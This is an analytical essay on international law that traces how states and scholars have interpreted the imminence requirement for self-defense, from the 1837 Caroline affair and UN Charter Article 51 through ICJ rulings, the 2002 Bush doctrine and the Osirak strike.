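# How states have stretched the imminence requirement for self-defense since 2002

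## What the UN Charter permits and what the Caroline letters said

International law forbids states to use force against one another but leaves them a right of self-defense. Much of the dispute over the *jus ad bellum*, the rules on when a state may resort to force, is about timing. Suppose a government's neighbor is making threats and building missiles. No one has found an order to fire, but within a year the missiles will be in bunkers too deep to bomb. The government could bomb the factory now, wait until crews begin to fuel the missiles, or wait until the first one is in the air. Each option has defenders among lawyers, who disagree mostly about the meaning of *imminence*, the requirement that an attack not yet begun be close enough to justify force now. The dispute is much older than 2002, but that year the Bush administration argued that states had to adapt the concept to terrorists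 and weapons of mass destruction, and governments have been testing its limits ever since.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, a 1945 treaty that nearly every state has joined, bars members from the "threat or use of force against the territorial integrity or political independence" of other states, and from any other force that conflicts with the organization's purposes. Article 51 makes an exception by preserving "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defense if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts "until the Security Council has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security", and a state that uses it must report to the Council immediately.

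On the usual view, only a grave use of force is an armed attack, so a state can violate Article 2(4), for example with a minor border incursion, without giving the other state a right to respond with military force. Thomas Oakley, in *Through the Looking Glass* (2020), written while he was a US Army lawyer teaching at West Point, notes that some states reject this distinction and see no gap between Articles 2(4) and 51. He also points out that the equally official French text says *agression armée* (armed aggression) instead of "armed attack", which might leave slightly more room for self-defense.

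The Security Council can authorize force in far more circumstances than a single state can lawfully use it alone. Under Article 39 it may find a "threat to the peace", and under Article 42 it may then act with air, sea or land forces, whether or not anyone has attacked. In November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, it allowed states to use "all necessary means". But such a decision takes nine of fifteen votes, and each of the five permanent members can block it. If a government's dangerous neighbor has an ally among those five, the government will probably get no authorization and will rely on Article 51 instead.

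Article 51 does not specify how much force a defender may use or whether it must try diplomacy first. Those limits, proportionality and necessity, come from customary international law, the unwritten law that states make through their conduct and their belief that the law requires or permits it (*opinio juris*). The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, treats both as rules of custom. James Green's survey of states' claims since 1945, *Docking the Caroline* (2006), found that states invoke both in nearly every case.

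Necessity means that no peaceful measure would meet the threat. On Green's reading of state practice, a defender must show that it tried peaceful means or could not reasonably have been expected to, but it need not exhaust diplomacy. Its survival need not be at stake either. States generally accepted Britain's war for the Falklands in 1982, although losing the islands hardly endangered Britain. The response must also come reasonably soon after the attack, but this requirement has been stretched to allow twenty-three days in the Falklands and five months in Kuwait, where the occupation was still going on.

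Proportionality limits force in self-defense to what is needed to stop the attack. Governments mostly judge a response against that goal and only secondarily against the scale of the original attack. When Israel fought Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006, Israel and Russia both applied this test and reached opposite conclusions. Green doubts that a war to change a regime could normally be proportionate. The law on conduct in war (jus in bello) has a separate proportionality rule, which weighs expected civilian harm against the military gain from a particular strike.

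### The burning of the *Caroline*

Lawyers who think a state may strike before an attack lands must account for the Charter's words "if an armed attack occurs". Ashley Deeks explains in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015) that they usually rely on the word "inherent". They argue that the Charter preserved the right states had before 1945, and they look to the letters about the steamboat *Caroline* to determine what that right allowed.

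In late 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River, and a small American steamer, the *Caroline*, began bringing them men, weapons and supplies from the New York shore. On 29 December Allan MacNab, the militia commander on the border, ordered a Royal Navy officer, Andrew Drew, to dispose of the ship. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Rebellion of Upper Canada*, Drew's party rowed to Navy Island, found that the *Caroline* had left, and crossed to Schlosser, on the American side, where the ship was moored for the night. They boarded it, set it on fire and sent it over the falls, and at least one American died.

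Britain's minister in Washington, Henry Fox, defended the raid in a letter reprinted by the History News Network. He called the ship "piratical" and pleaded "the necessity of self-defense and self-preservation". He added that American law had lapsed along that stretch of border and that people in Upper Canada had already suffered from the violence. The American minister in London, Andrew Stevenson, told the British foreign secretary that there had been no imminent danger. The quarrel cooled until November 1840, when New York authorities arrested a British subject, Alexander McLeod, and put him on trial for murder over the raid. London insisted that he could not be personally liable for an official act, and the jury acquitted him. In *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, Matthew Waxman (2018) thinks war might have been unstoppable if New York had hanged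 him.

Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, set out his test in a letter to Fox on 24 April 1841. He wrote that Britain had to show a "necessity of self-defense" that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He repeated the test on 27 July 1842 to Lord Ashburton, whom London had sent to settle the dispute. Ashburton replied the next day that they were "perfectly agreed as to the general principles of international law". He thought the facts met the test as well as those of any similar case in history, but he and Webster never agreed on the facts.

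### The formula, phrase by phrase

Two of Webster's phrases, "instant" and "no moment for deliberation", are about time. He indicated how little time he meant by asking Britain to prove that its men could not have waited for daylight. Later lawyers drew the requirement of imminence from these words, although the formula does not include the word "imminent".

"Overwhelming" describes how serious the need must be. Some readers take it to limit self-defense to threats against a state's existence or vital interests, a stricter standard than any that states have applied to actual attacks since 1945.

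Webster's phrase "no choice of means" concerned alternatives to the attack. He wanted proof that a warning to the people on board was "impracticable, or would have been unavailing", and that seizing and holding the ship would not have been enough. He therefore accepted that a warning could be omitted for a good reason. This test is close to the modern idea of necessity.

Under the letter's next sentence, even if necessity justified a raid into American territory, the raiders must have done nothing "unreasonable or excessive", and their act had to be "limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it". Modern lawyers trace the proportionality requirement to this sentence, though it does not settle what the force should be proportionate to.

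Webster listed the conditions to argue that Britain had not met them, and he emphasized the unarmed men asleep on board and the ship burning above the falls. The resulting test is very strict. Deeks reports that the political scientist Michael Doyle said virtually no use of force in history satisfies it.

### A test of timing, or of necessity?

Oakley thinks lawyers have focused on the wrong part of Webster's sentence. A border skirmish can be imminent without requiring a military response, while a more serious threat may be some way off but soon impossible to stop. He therefore reads Webster as setting three conditions. Someone must have threatened or committed an armed attack or its equivalent; alternatives to force must have failed or be impracticable; and the state must have reliable intelligence that it needs to use force now to protect its "national security interests". On this reading,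 imminence is evidence of necessity rather than a separate condition.

This reading can rule out force as well as permit it. In 2018 John Bolton, shortly before he became US national security adviser, argued that Webster's test allowed a strike on North Korea. Oakley answered that there had plainly been a choice of means, since diplomacy later led to talks. But in *Through the Looking Glass, Again*, an April 2026 essay for the Lieber Institute, he went further, arguing that the last chance to act can create a necessity even when no attack is imminent. This happens when an adversary is close to "strategic immunity", the point at which military action against it would have unacceptable consequences. Others similarly argue that a threat *becomes* imminent when the last window of opportunity to stop it is about to close.

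In *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World* (2014), Noam Lubell treats imminence as a requirement in addition to necessity and proportionality, which matters only when the attack is still in the future. An attack may be imminent while diplomacy can still avert it, and then force is not necessary. Oakley argues the reverse case, that it can be necessary to act against an attack that is not imminent. Lubell recognizes that someone might make this argument but calls it controversial.

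Oakley has a point about the wording, because "instant" in Webster's sentence describes "necessity". But a necessity that leaves months to plan the operation is hard to call "instant". His third condition seems the weakest. He takes "national security interests" from Webster's remark that self-defense serves the "preservation" of nations, but concedes that "preservation" was a concept without limits in Webster's day. Lubell notes that the ICJ has refused to let states go beyond Article 51 to "protect perceived security interests".

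The rebels had already invaded British Canada when the British destroyed the *Caroline*, according to archival research by the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese. In *Destroying the Caroline* (2018), he notes that Navy Island, which the rebels held, belonged to British Canada, and that they had been shelling the Canadian shore and boats on the river. He concluded that the raid was most easily viewed as an effort to "degrade a weeks-old attack". Most lawyers, including Green in 2006, have treated the *Caroline* as a case of striking first, on the understanding that the rebels had not yet attacked. But the English jurist Robert Phillimore, whom Forcese quotes in the chapter *The Merits of the Case*, wrote in 1842 of rebels firing "day and night" on the British frontier.

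Waxman admitted that he had made the usual mistake. Green, in his later *Book Review* of Forcese, found the old reading less credible than he had thought, though he did not abandon it entirely. The ship had docked for the night, so one could argue that one attack had ended and the next had not begun. Forcese, in the chapter *Impasse*, cites an American prisoner who claimed to have heard the ship's watch tell the company to sleep well because they would be ferrying more men in the morning. But reinforcements for a force that is already on a state's soil and shooting look much more like a continuing attack than a future one. The raid is therefore a weak precedent for striking a state that has not yet done anything. Green allows that the formula may have developed independently of these facts, and if so, its authority has to come from what states did with it later.

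### From anticipatory self-defense to preventive force

The terms are easiest to follow in order, working backward from the attack. Once the attack is under way, Article 51 plainly applies. The Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein used the term interceptive self-defense for the stage just before that, when the enemy has committed itself "in an ostensibly irrevocable way" but no strike has landed yet.

*Anticipatory self-defense* is force used against an armed attack that is imminent but has not begun. The standard example is June 1967, when Israel attacked the Egyptian air force after Egypt had massed forces on Israel's border and closed the Straits of Tiran. Deeks notes that the attack drew little criticism in the Security Council or the General Assembly, but Lubell cautions that lawyers differ over how to interpret the events and the positions that states took.

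*Preventive force* is force used against a threat that is not yet imminent. One example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981. Israel claimed the threat was imminent, arguing that if it waited it could not destroy the reactor at all. This last-window argument became common some twenty years later. Almost all states condemned the strike. Britain used Webster's vocabulary and found "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence".

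Deeks places another category between these two, which she calls pre-emptive force. It is directed against a specific, tangible course of action that will shortly turn into an attack. She concedes that it is hard to distinguish from preventive force, because the distinction depends on how good the intelligence is. The Bush administration's "preemption" included cases that many lawyers would call preventive. Most of the argument since 2002 has been about this middle category.

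### How custom forms, and why states' letters count

The governments that condemned the Osirak strike gave different reasons. Some objected that the threat was not imminent, which implies that they might have accepted a strike against an imminent threat. Many others held that a threat alone never justifies force. The reasons matter because customary law is formed by what states do together with what they believe the law to be, so the same condemnation supports a different rule depending on the belief behind it.

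The ICJ has looked for "constant and uniform" practice before finding a custom, and an exchange of letters between two governments in 1842 falls far short of that. Webster's test did not describe how states behaved in his own day. Britain bombarded Copenhagen in 1807 for the sake of "the nation's preservation", and Green doubts that this, or the American incursions into Spanish Florida, could have met the test. A single incident can still grow into a rule if other states later adopt what was claimed in it, but Green found few that had. Israel cited the *Caroline* over its rescue of hostages at Entebbe in 1976, and again in 1981 to argue that it did not apply. Iraq invoked it against Iran in 1980, and Ghana used Webster's words during the Cuban missile crisis. The Nuremberg tribunal relied on the formula when it rejected Germany's excuse for invading Norway, but the ICJ had never cited it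 when Green wrote.

Green concludes that the Caroline formula itself is not custom, though its core of necessity and proportionality is. He left open whether anticipatory self-defense is lawful, but observed that the states which claim it almost always assert that the threat was imminent. The ICJ has not settled the matter either. In *Nicaragua* (1986) and *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), it declined to express a view on force against an imminent attack because the parties had not raised the question.

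Conduct alone reveals little about whether a government believes it is acting lawfully. A government that bombs a reactor may think the law allows it, or may not care. The reporting duty in Article 51 is useful to lawyers because a government that writes to the Security Council commits itself to a legal ground, which gives other states a definite claim to accept or reject. Governments have political motives for what they write in these letters, but all state practice has political motives, as Green points out, and if that disqualified a legal claim, there would be no customary international law.

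A state's letter to the Security Council can also differ from what its politicians say. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, President Trump told reporters that Soleimani had been plotting "imminent and sinister attacks". Oakley notes that the letter to the Council came days later and relied on "an escalating series of armed attacks" by Iran. The letter is better evidence of what the United States believed the law to be, although a government will naturally choose the ground it finds easiest to defend.

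Silence from other states is harder to use as evidence of legal change. Hardly any state commented when Israel destroyed a nearly complete reactor at al-Kibar in Syria in September 2007, unlike after its 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Deeks suggests that states may have become more tolerant of early strikes against nuclear programs, but she notes differences between the cases, including that Syria had built its reactor in secret, and warns that one incident cannot prove a change in the law.

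## The view that force is lawful only after an armed attack begins

On the strictest reading of Article 51, a state acting alone may use force only once an armed attack has begun. If its neighbor is building missiles, it can arm, move troops to the border, protest and go to the Security Council, but it cannot bomb the missile sites. Josef Kunz took this view in *Individual and Collective Self-Defense in Article 51 of the Charter* (1947), two years after the San Francisco conference that drew up the Charter. He wrote that an armed attack is "something that has taken place" and that an imminent one "does not suffice".

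### The wording and the drafting of 1945

Strict readers note that Articles 2(4) and 39 of the Charter both mention threats, so the drafters could have done the same in Article 51 but instead wrote "if an armed attack occurs". That condition would seem to serve little purpose if it were only an example of when a state may defend itself. Nolte and Randelzhofer (2012), in *Article 51*, a chapter of a standard Oxford commentary on the Charter, report that the prevailing view excludes self-defense where no armed attack occurs, though some commentators support that view ambiguously.

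The French text requires that a member "est l'objet" (is the object) of an *agression armée*. Kunz, who misquoted the phrase as *agression militaire*, found it clearer than the English because "aggression" shows that the attack must be illegal. The French wording is less helpful on timing. Strict readers can point to the present tense, but opponents can answer that a state may be the object of an aggression before the first shell lands.

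The Dumbarton Oaks Proposals, the great powers' 1944 draft of the UN Charter, had no article on self-defense. According to Kunz, the conference added one because of Latin American concerns. Latin American governments had agreed in the Act of Chapultepec to treat aggression against one American state as aggression against all, and they feared that a Security Council veto could stop them from helping each other. The United States proposed what is now Article 51 to reassure them, and a committee on regional arrangements worked it out in May 1945. The delegates were thinking mainly about who could help a victim, and much less about when the victim could use force. Kunz did not base his reading of the article on this history, citing a rule of the pre-war world court that lawyers should not turn to drafting records when a text is clear.

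The best historical evidence for the strict reading is in the American delegation's published minutes. Green Hackworth, the State Department's legal adviser, remarked that the wording greatly narrowed the right of self-defense by tying it to an armed attack. Harold Stassen, one of the delegates, replied that this was deliberate, because the delegation did not want states to use the right before an attack had occurred. Another official asked about a hostile fleet that had set out for the Americas but had not yet attacked. Stassen thought the United States could send its own fleet to be ready but could not attack first.

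The conversation carries some weight because the Americans wrote the proposal, but it was private to their delegation, and the other governments that signed the Charter never agreed to what was said. Lawyers who reject the strict reading cite the San Francisco committee that dealt with Article 2(4), which reported that the legitimate use of arms in self-defense remained unimpaired. The record seems to favor the strict reading but does not come close to proving it.

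### Reasons to want a fixed line

Nolte and Randelzhofer rely mainly on the Charter's purpose, which was to restrict force by individual states as far as possible. They admit that their reading can leave a state without effective protection until the Security Council acts, which it may never do. In their view, the drafters accepted this gap in protection because armed exchanges across a border escalate so easily. Their argument concerns small armed incidents, which they think a state must handle on its own territory or by peaceful means, but it applies at least as well to a threat when nobody has fired.

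Kunz worried more about pretext. He observed that every state determined to go to war pleads self-defense, and he took the Pact of Paris of 1928, in which states renounced war, as a warning. Because the American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, had declared in a note that each nation was the sole judge of what self-defense required, Kunz thought it fair to ask whether anyone could violate the pact.

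After an armed attack, other governments, inspectors and journalists can often establish that it happened and who was responsible. When a government expects an attack months away, the only evidence is its own intelligence, which it will seldom publish in full. If it strikes first and the intelligence was wrong, it may never find out.

Although Kunz was strict about timing, he thought that even a small border incident was an armed attack, that Article 51 did not require necessity or proportionality, and that a defender could carry the war to victory and impose a peace treaty. The ICJ has since taken the opposite view on border incidents, necessity and proportionality.

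### An older right, and the first blow

The main legal reply is that Article 51 preserved an older right by calling it "inherent". In a passage Lubell quotes, the British lawyer Derek Bowett argued in 1958 that Article 51 does not restrict "the traditional right of self-defence" so as to exclude action against an imminent danger.

Nolte and Randelzhofer describe a narrower prevailing view, in which "inherent" means only that states outside the United Nations also have the right and that members may help them. They also give a reason to doubt that a well-defined older right existed to preserve. Until the early twentieth century, international law let states wage war freely, so they had little need to plead self-defense or work out its limits. Anyone who wants to keep the older right must therefore define it. The *Caroline* letters provide one definition, but lawyers have used the same argument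 to defend using force to protect economic interests abroad, and Kellogg's version had no outside judge.

In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that the inherent right of self-defense could hardly be anything other than customary (para. 176), which helps Bowett. But it added that the Charter had "confirmed and influenced" the right's present content, which helps his opponents. The customary right survived the Charter, but not necessarily in the form it had in 1842.

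The moral objection is harder to answer. Lubell sees merit in the case against all anticipatory force, but also in the argument that it is unreasonable to expect a state facing a devastating attack to wait until its cities are hit. Kunz conceded that domestic law does not require a person to wait in this way, and even allowed that the armed attack condition might sometimes mean "too little".

Kunz noted that domestic courts with compulsory jurisdiction can examine a person's plea of self-defense, while the Charter provides no such court for states. He also held that necessity can sometimes excuse an act but never justify it. A strict reader can build on this to argue that a state that truly had to strike first broke the law but deserves leniency. This keeps the rule intact, but it gives little help to a legal adviser whose government asks beforehand whether it may act.

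UN officials have sided with Bowett on this point. A panel appointed by the Secretary-General reported in 2004 that "long established international law" lets a state act against an imminent attack if nothing else would deflect it and the action is proportionate. The Secretary-General wrote in his 2005 report that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats.

Naderi (2026), in *Weapons of Legal Justification*, argues that such agreement is partly an illusion, produced by mostly Western scholars and military manuals that cite one another until a contested claim looks like settled law. The worry is reasonable, but advocates of the strict view can also make contested claims look settled. Naderi attributes to the ICJ a phrase limiting self-defense to "genuine, present armed aggression", but the footnote cites a 2025 statement by legal scholars, not a judgment.

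### An attack that is already on its way

How much the first-blow objection matters depends on when an attack begins, and strict readers generally hold that it begins before the weapon hits. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, treats it as uncontroversial that a state may use force to halt an attack that has started, whether or not it has caused damage. A state can therefore shoot down a missile in flight and strike its launcher before the missile lands.

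Yoram Dinstein's concept of interceptive self-defense allows force slightly earlier, once the attacker has irrevocably committed itself. In his best-known example, Pearl Harbor, he argued that the United States could lawfully have sunk the Japanese carriers while they were crossing the Pacific in 1941, before any aircraft had taken off. Stassen gave the opposite answer about a fleet at sea. Both men thought the Charter required an armed attack, but they disagreed about whether a fleet that its government could still recall had begun one. The strict reading gives a much clearer line than imminence does, but it still requires some judgment.

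Even on the strict view, a state that has been attacked may sometimes use force to prevent further attacks. Roscini reports that lawyers generally accept this when the attack was part of a broader campaign. If the attack was isolated and is over, a late response is an unlawful reprisal.

The hard case for this view is therefore fairly narrow. The enemy has prepared but not launched a first attack, and the defender could neither stop it nor survive it once it was launched. An imminent surprise nuclear strike would be such a case, but most of the early strikes that governments have defended since 1945 were not, because the attack they feared was further off.

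Roscini notes that lawyers still debate whether customary law allows force even when an attack is imminent. If it does, he would require that the attack be unavoidable and so close that there is "genuinely no time" for alternatives. He finds no basis in Article 51 or the general practice of states for force against a merely possible attack.

### The Court's rulings, case by case

The ICJ decides disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and its judgments bind only the parties. Its advisory opinions, which UN bodies request, are not binding. Governments and lawyers on every side still cite both.

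**Nicaragua v. United States (1986).** The United States had trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and had mined Nicaraguan harbors and attacked oil installations. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose own rebels it accused Nicaragua of supplying. It took no part in the merits stage. Because of a US reservation to its acceptance of jurisdiction, the International Court of Justice could not apply the UN Charter directly and decided the case under customary international law.

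In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice expressed no view on imminent attack, because the parties relied only on "an armed attack which has already occurred" (paragraph 194). It held that individual self-defense is "subject to the State concerned having been the victim of an armed attack" (paragraph 195). Sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack if its scale and effects are large enough, but giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not. The Court rejected the United States' claim of collective self-defense. It left open what the direct victim of force short of an armed attack may do in response (paragraph 210).

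The United States had also cited Nicaragua's military buildup as proof of aggressive intent, an argument that resembles later ones about weapons programs. The Court answered in paragraph 269 that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted, and that this holds for all states "without exception".

Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, dissented. He worried that readers would take the judgment to limit self-defense to cases where an armed attack had occurred, and he rejected reading Article 51 as if it were worded "if, and only if".

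In *Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some states argued that merely possessing them was an unlawful threat. In paragraph 47 the Court said that a threat is illegal under Article 2(4) if the force threatened would be illegal. In paragraph 48 it declined to treat possession alone as a threat, because whether possession is a threat depends on how the state intends to use the weapons. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) concludes from this that possessing weapons of any kind does not justify force against the owner without an imminent threat of attack.

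In paragraph 97 of its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said it could not conclude definitively whether using them would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on the corresponding part of the answer, which passed on the president's casting vote. The passage concerns the weapons a state may use when it already has a right of self-defense, and it raises no new doubt about when that right begins. The Court also observed in paragraph 39 that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed", which weakens any claim that Article 51 applies differently to nuclear weapons.

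**Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros (1997)** was a case about a dam, but lawyers cite it in arguments over imminence. Hungary had abandoned a joint project with Czechoslovakia and pleaded a state of necessity on environmental grounds. The Court wrote in paragraph 54 that a long-term peril might count as "imminent" once it was established as certain and inevitable, "however far off it might be". This is the closest the judges have come to the "last window of opportunity" argument. Lubell doubts that the reasoning carries over to war, because scientists can measure an environmental danger in ways that nobody can measure another government's intentions. Kunz's distinction between necessity and self-defense supports his doubt.

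**Oil Platforms (2003).** During the Iran–Iraq war, American forces destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a US-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defense, partly to deter further attacks. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce.

The Court held in paragraph 57 that the United States bore "the burden of proof" to show that it had been the victim of an armed attack by Iran. The evidence about the missile and the mine did not meet that burden. The Court did not rule out that mining a single military vessel could trigger self-defense. It also found that the strikes were not necessary, partly because the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms. The Court still rejected Iran's claim for reparation because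 the strikes had not infringed the freedom of commerce that the treaty protected.

Naderi reads the case as authority that anticipated harm cannot justify force. That goes too far, because the United States argued from attacks it said had already happened. The burden of proof does make early strikes harder to justify, since a future attack is harder to prove than a past one. Judge Bruno Simma agreed that the American strikes were not lawful self-defense, but he wanted to allow limited defensive force against hostile acts below the level of an armed attack (*agression armée*).

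In its 2004 Wall opinion, requested by the General Assembly, the International Court of Justice considered the legal consequences of the barrier that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. Israel had defended the barrier as self-defense against terrorist attacks. In paragraph 139 the Court described Article 51 as recognizing self-defense in the case of an armed attack "by one State against another State". It noted that Israel did not attribute the attacks to a foreign state and that the threat came from inside territory Israel controlled, and concluded that Article 51 had no relevance. Several judges objected, among them Rosalyn Higgins, who found nothing in the text that limits armed attacks to those by states. The opinion does not address how early a state may strike, because the attacks on Israelis had already happened and the dispute was about who can commit an armed attack.

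The International Court of Justice came closest to the question of whether force is lawful before an armed attack begins in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Congo had consented to Ugandan troops near the border before August 1998. That month, Uganda sent its forces much deeper into the country. According to McGuinness's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2006), the Court found that Uganda's operations there until June 2003 violated the ban on force.

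Parts of Uganda's case sounded like a claim of anticipatory self-defense. In a passage that Naderi quotes, Uganda claimed to have responded to a "grave threat" as Congo and Sudan prepared to attack its forces. But it also insisted that it had not used force against an anticipated attack, and relied on raids by rebels based in Congo. So in paragraph 143 the judges repeated their reservation from 1986 and said that it applied to this case too.

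The Court examined a document in which Uganda's military High Command had set out its reasons for staying in Congo. The document mentioned no armed attack that had already occurred, and the Court called the security needs it listed "essentially preventative". Uganda had also never reported an armed attack to the Security Council, and the Court found no satisfactory proof that Congo was behind the rebel raids. In paragraph 148, the Court held that Article 51 justifies force "only within the strict confines there laid down" and does not allow a state to use force "to protect perceived security interests beyond these parameters". It added that a concerned state has other means, in particular the Security Council. *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans* finds a "certain lack of balance" in the Court's description of the dispute but considers its conclusions generally correct in law.

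No ruling up to October 2026 appears to have decided whether a state may strike first against an imminent attack. Russia invoked Article 51 when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but Ukraine could sue only under the Genocide Convention. In 2024 the Court held that it had no jurisdiction over the claim that the invasion itself breached that treaty. In its 2024 opinion on Israel's occupation, the Court found that security concerns could not override the ban on acquiring territory by force, which is consistent with paragraph 148 but does not settle when self-defense may begin.

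### What the Court's silence shows

Neither party in the Nicaragua case relied on imminent attack, which gave the Court a good reason to avoid the question but did not strictly require it to. In paragraph 266 of the judgment, the Court said it had to consider all relevant rules on its own initiative, even ones neither side had invoked. It also examined whether a state may use force collectively against acts short of an armed attack, although the United States had claimed no such right. The Court could have discussed imminent attack too, but it probably did not want to, since the point would not have changed the outcome and states were divided on it.

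Strict readers rely on paragraph 195, which requires a state to have been "the victim of an armed attack". But in paragraph 194 the judges said they were expressing no view on force against imminent attacks, and they would have had no reason to say so if they meant the next paragraph to forbid it. Their reservation does not permit such force either. A government that quotes paragraph 194 as if it preserved a right to use such force reads as much into it as Schwebel feared others would.

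The parties' behavior may be more informative than the judges' reticence. In each contested case, the state that had used force said it was responding to attacks that had already happened, even when, like Uganda, it had evidently been thinking about future ones. In paragraph 211 of the Nicaragua judgment, the Court itself took the absence of an American claim as an indication of *opinio juris*. By the same reasoning, the shortage of purely anticipatory claims in court is weak evidence that governments do not trust the argument. It is weak because states choose their safest arguments in court, as they do in their letters to the Security Council.

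Paragraph 148 cannot support the full strict reading. Read alone, it is partly circular as a ban on preventive force. It forbids force beyond the limits of Article 51, but a government that thinks those limits allow force at the last opportunity to stop an attack can claim to be within them. Five paragraphs earlier, the judges had also declined to say whether Article 51 permits force against an imminent attack.

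The ICJ's 2005 judgment against Uganda in Armed Activities weakens the case for preventive force more than the case for force against an imminent attack. The Court described Uganda's aims as preventative, held that Article 51 does not allow force to protect perceived security interests beyond its strict limits, and pointed states with such concerns to the Security Council. It had also found in 1986 that states may arm as they like unless they have agreed otherwise, and had declined in 1996 to treat possession of nuclear weapons as an unlawful threat. Together, these findings leave very little room for attacking a rival because of what it might one day do with its weapons. A lawyer defending such an attack before the ICJ would have to argue that the state faced an imminent armed attack, not just a threat to its security interests. The Court has never ruled on how close that attack must be.

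## The Bush doctrine and the case for striking before a threat is imminent

In September 2002, a year after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, the George W. Bush administration published a National Security Strategy, a policy statement that Congress requires of presidents. In a few paragraphs of one chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, the administration agreed that the law had long allowed a state to strike first against an imminent attack, but argued for changing what counts as imminent.

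### The argument of the 2002 Strategy

The Bush administration thought deterrence had worked against the Soviet Union because Soviet leaders were cautious and regarded weapons of mass destruction as a last resort. It expected deterrence to work less well against what it called "rogue states", including Iraq and North Korea, because it thought their leaders were more willing to gamble with their people's lives. It expected deterrence to fail against terrorists, who seek martyrdom and have no country to retaliate against.

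Jurists had usually looked for a visible mobilization of armies, navies and air forces before calling an attack imminent. The 2002 National Security Strategy argued that rogue states and terrorists know they would lose a conventional fight, so they will turn to weapons that they can hide, deliver covertly and use without notice. A government that waits for troops to gather at the border may therefore get no warning of an attack. The strategy proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to these enemies, and argued that the case for acting early grows with the size of the threat, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

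That clause covers two different situations. In one, a terrorist cell has a bomb and has decided to use it, but the intelligence services do not know when. Most lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defense would probably let a state act in that case. In the other, a hostile government is working on a weapon that it may finish years from now and may never use. The strategy does not distinguish between the two, but Bush's introduction promised action against "emerging threats before they are fully formed", which suggests the second.

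Supporters also blurred the line between imminent and emerging threats. *The New National Security Strategy*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, defended a right to act against *imminent* threats and in the next sentence quoted Bush's promise about *emerging* ones. It also argued that a credible threat to strike might discourage a government from seeking such weapons. That could happen, but the same threat also gives a frightened government a reason to finish its weapon sooner and hide the work better.

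The claim that deterrence would fail seems much stronger for terrorists than for governments. The 2002 National Security Strategy argued that rogue states wanted weapons of mass destruction partly to stop the United States from deterring or repelling their aggression. But a government that wants a weapon for that purpose is itself practicing deterrence, and it loses most of the benefit once it fires. The strategy tried to extend its argument to governments by pointing to the overlap between states that sponsor terrorism and states that pursue these weapons, presumably because such a state might give a weapon to terrorists. It offered no general reason to expect this, so the argument would need evidence about the particular government.

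The 2002 National Security Strategy did accept some restraints. It said that the United States would not use force against every emerging threat and that other nations should not use preemption "as a pretext for aggression". It also promised better intelligence, consultation with allies and measured force against specific threats. These promises concern American policy, and no other government could use them to tell a lawful strike from a pretext.

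Chris Bordelon (2005), a Pennsylvania lawyer writing in the *Chapman Law Review*, criticized the drafters for treating the timing of self-defense as settled law when states and scholars were still arguing about it. He also thought they had not properly considered necessity and proportionality, and had never identified what authority allowed the United States to adapt the law by itself. The last criticism is the most damaging because a new claim becomes customary law only if other states accept it.

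The administration published its second National Security Strategy in March 2006, three years after invading Iraq, where it had found no weapons of mass destruction. The new text put more weight on diplomacy as the preferred way to stop the spread of such weapons. But it kept the option of using force before an attack, along with the earlier wording about uncertainty over the attack's time and place. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2006) appealed to "long-standing principles of self defense". CBS News's *Bush Reaffirms Strike-First Policy* quotes the new text's statement that the place of preemption "remains the same". J.D. Crouch, the deputy national security adviser, called the new version "the same broad strategy" in the White House's *Press Briefing on the National Security Strategy* (2006).

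Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, conceded to a Washington audience that "we need better intelligence". This was a significant concession because, if a state may act without knowing when or where an attack will come, little besides intelligence about the enemy's intentions distinguishes self-defense from aggression. Whether later administrations revived the doctrine is still disputed.

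### Osirak, the precedent against it

The 2002 National Security Strategy stated that the United States had "long maintained the option of preemptive actions". In June 1981, however, the United States joined the rest of the Security Council in condemning Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, the best-known strike on a weapons program.

In its *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government claimed to know from reliable sources that Iraq had designed the reactor to make atomic bombs for use against Israel and would start it up in early July or early September 1981. According to *The Israeli Aerial Raid Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*, a law journal article, Begin maintained that diplomacy had failed and that bombing the reactor once it was running would expose the people of Baghdad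 to radiation. The reactor's start was therefore weeks away, but an Iraqi bomb was further off, and nobody knew whether Iraq would use it.

Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, told the UN Security Council that the raid was self-defense "well within the meaning of Article 51". He also argued that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel for more than thirty years and had refused even an armistice, which suggested that the fighting had never legally ended.

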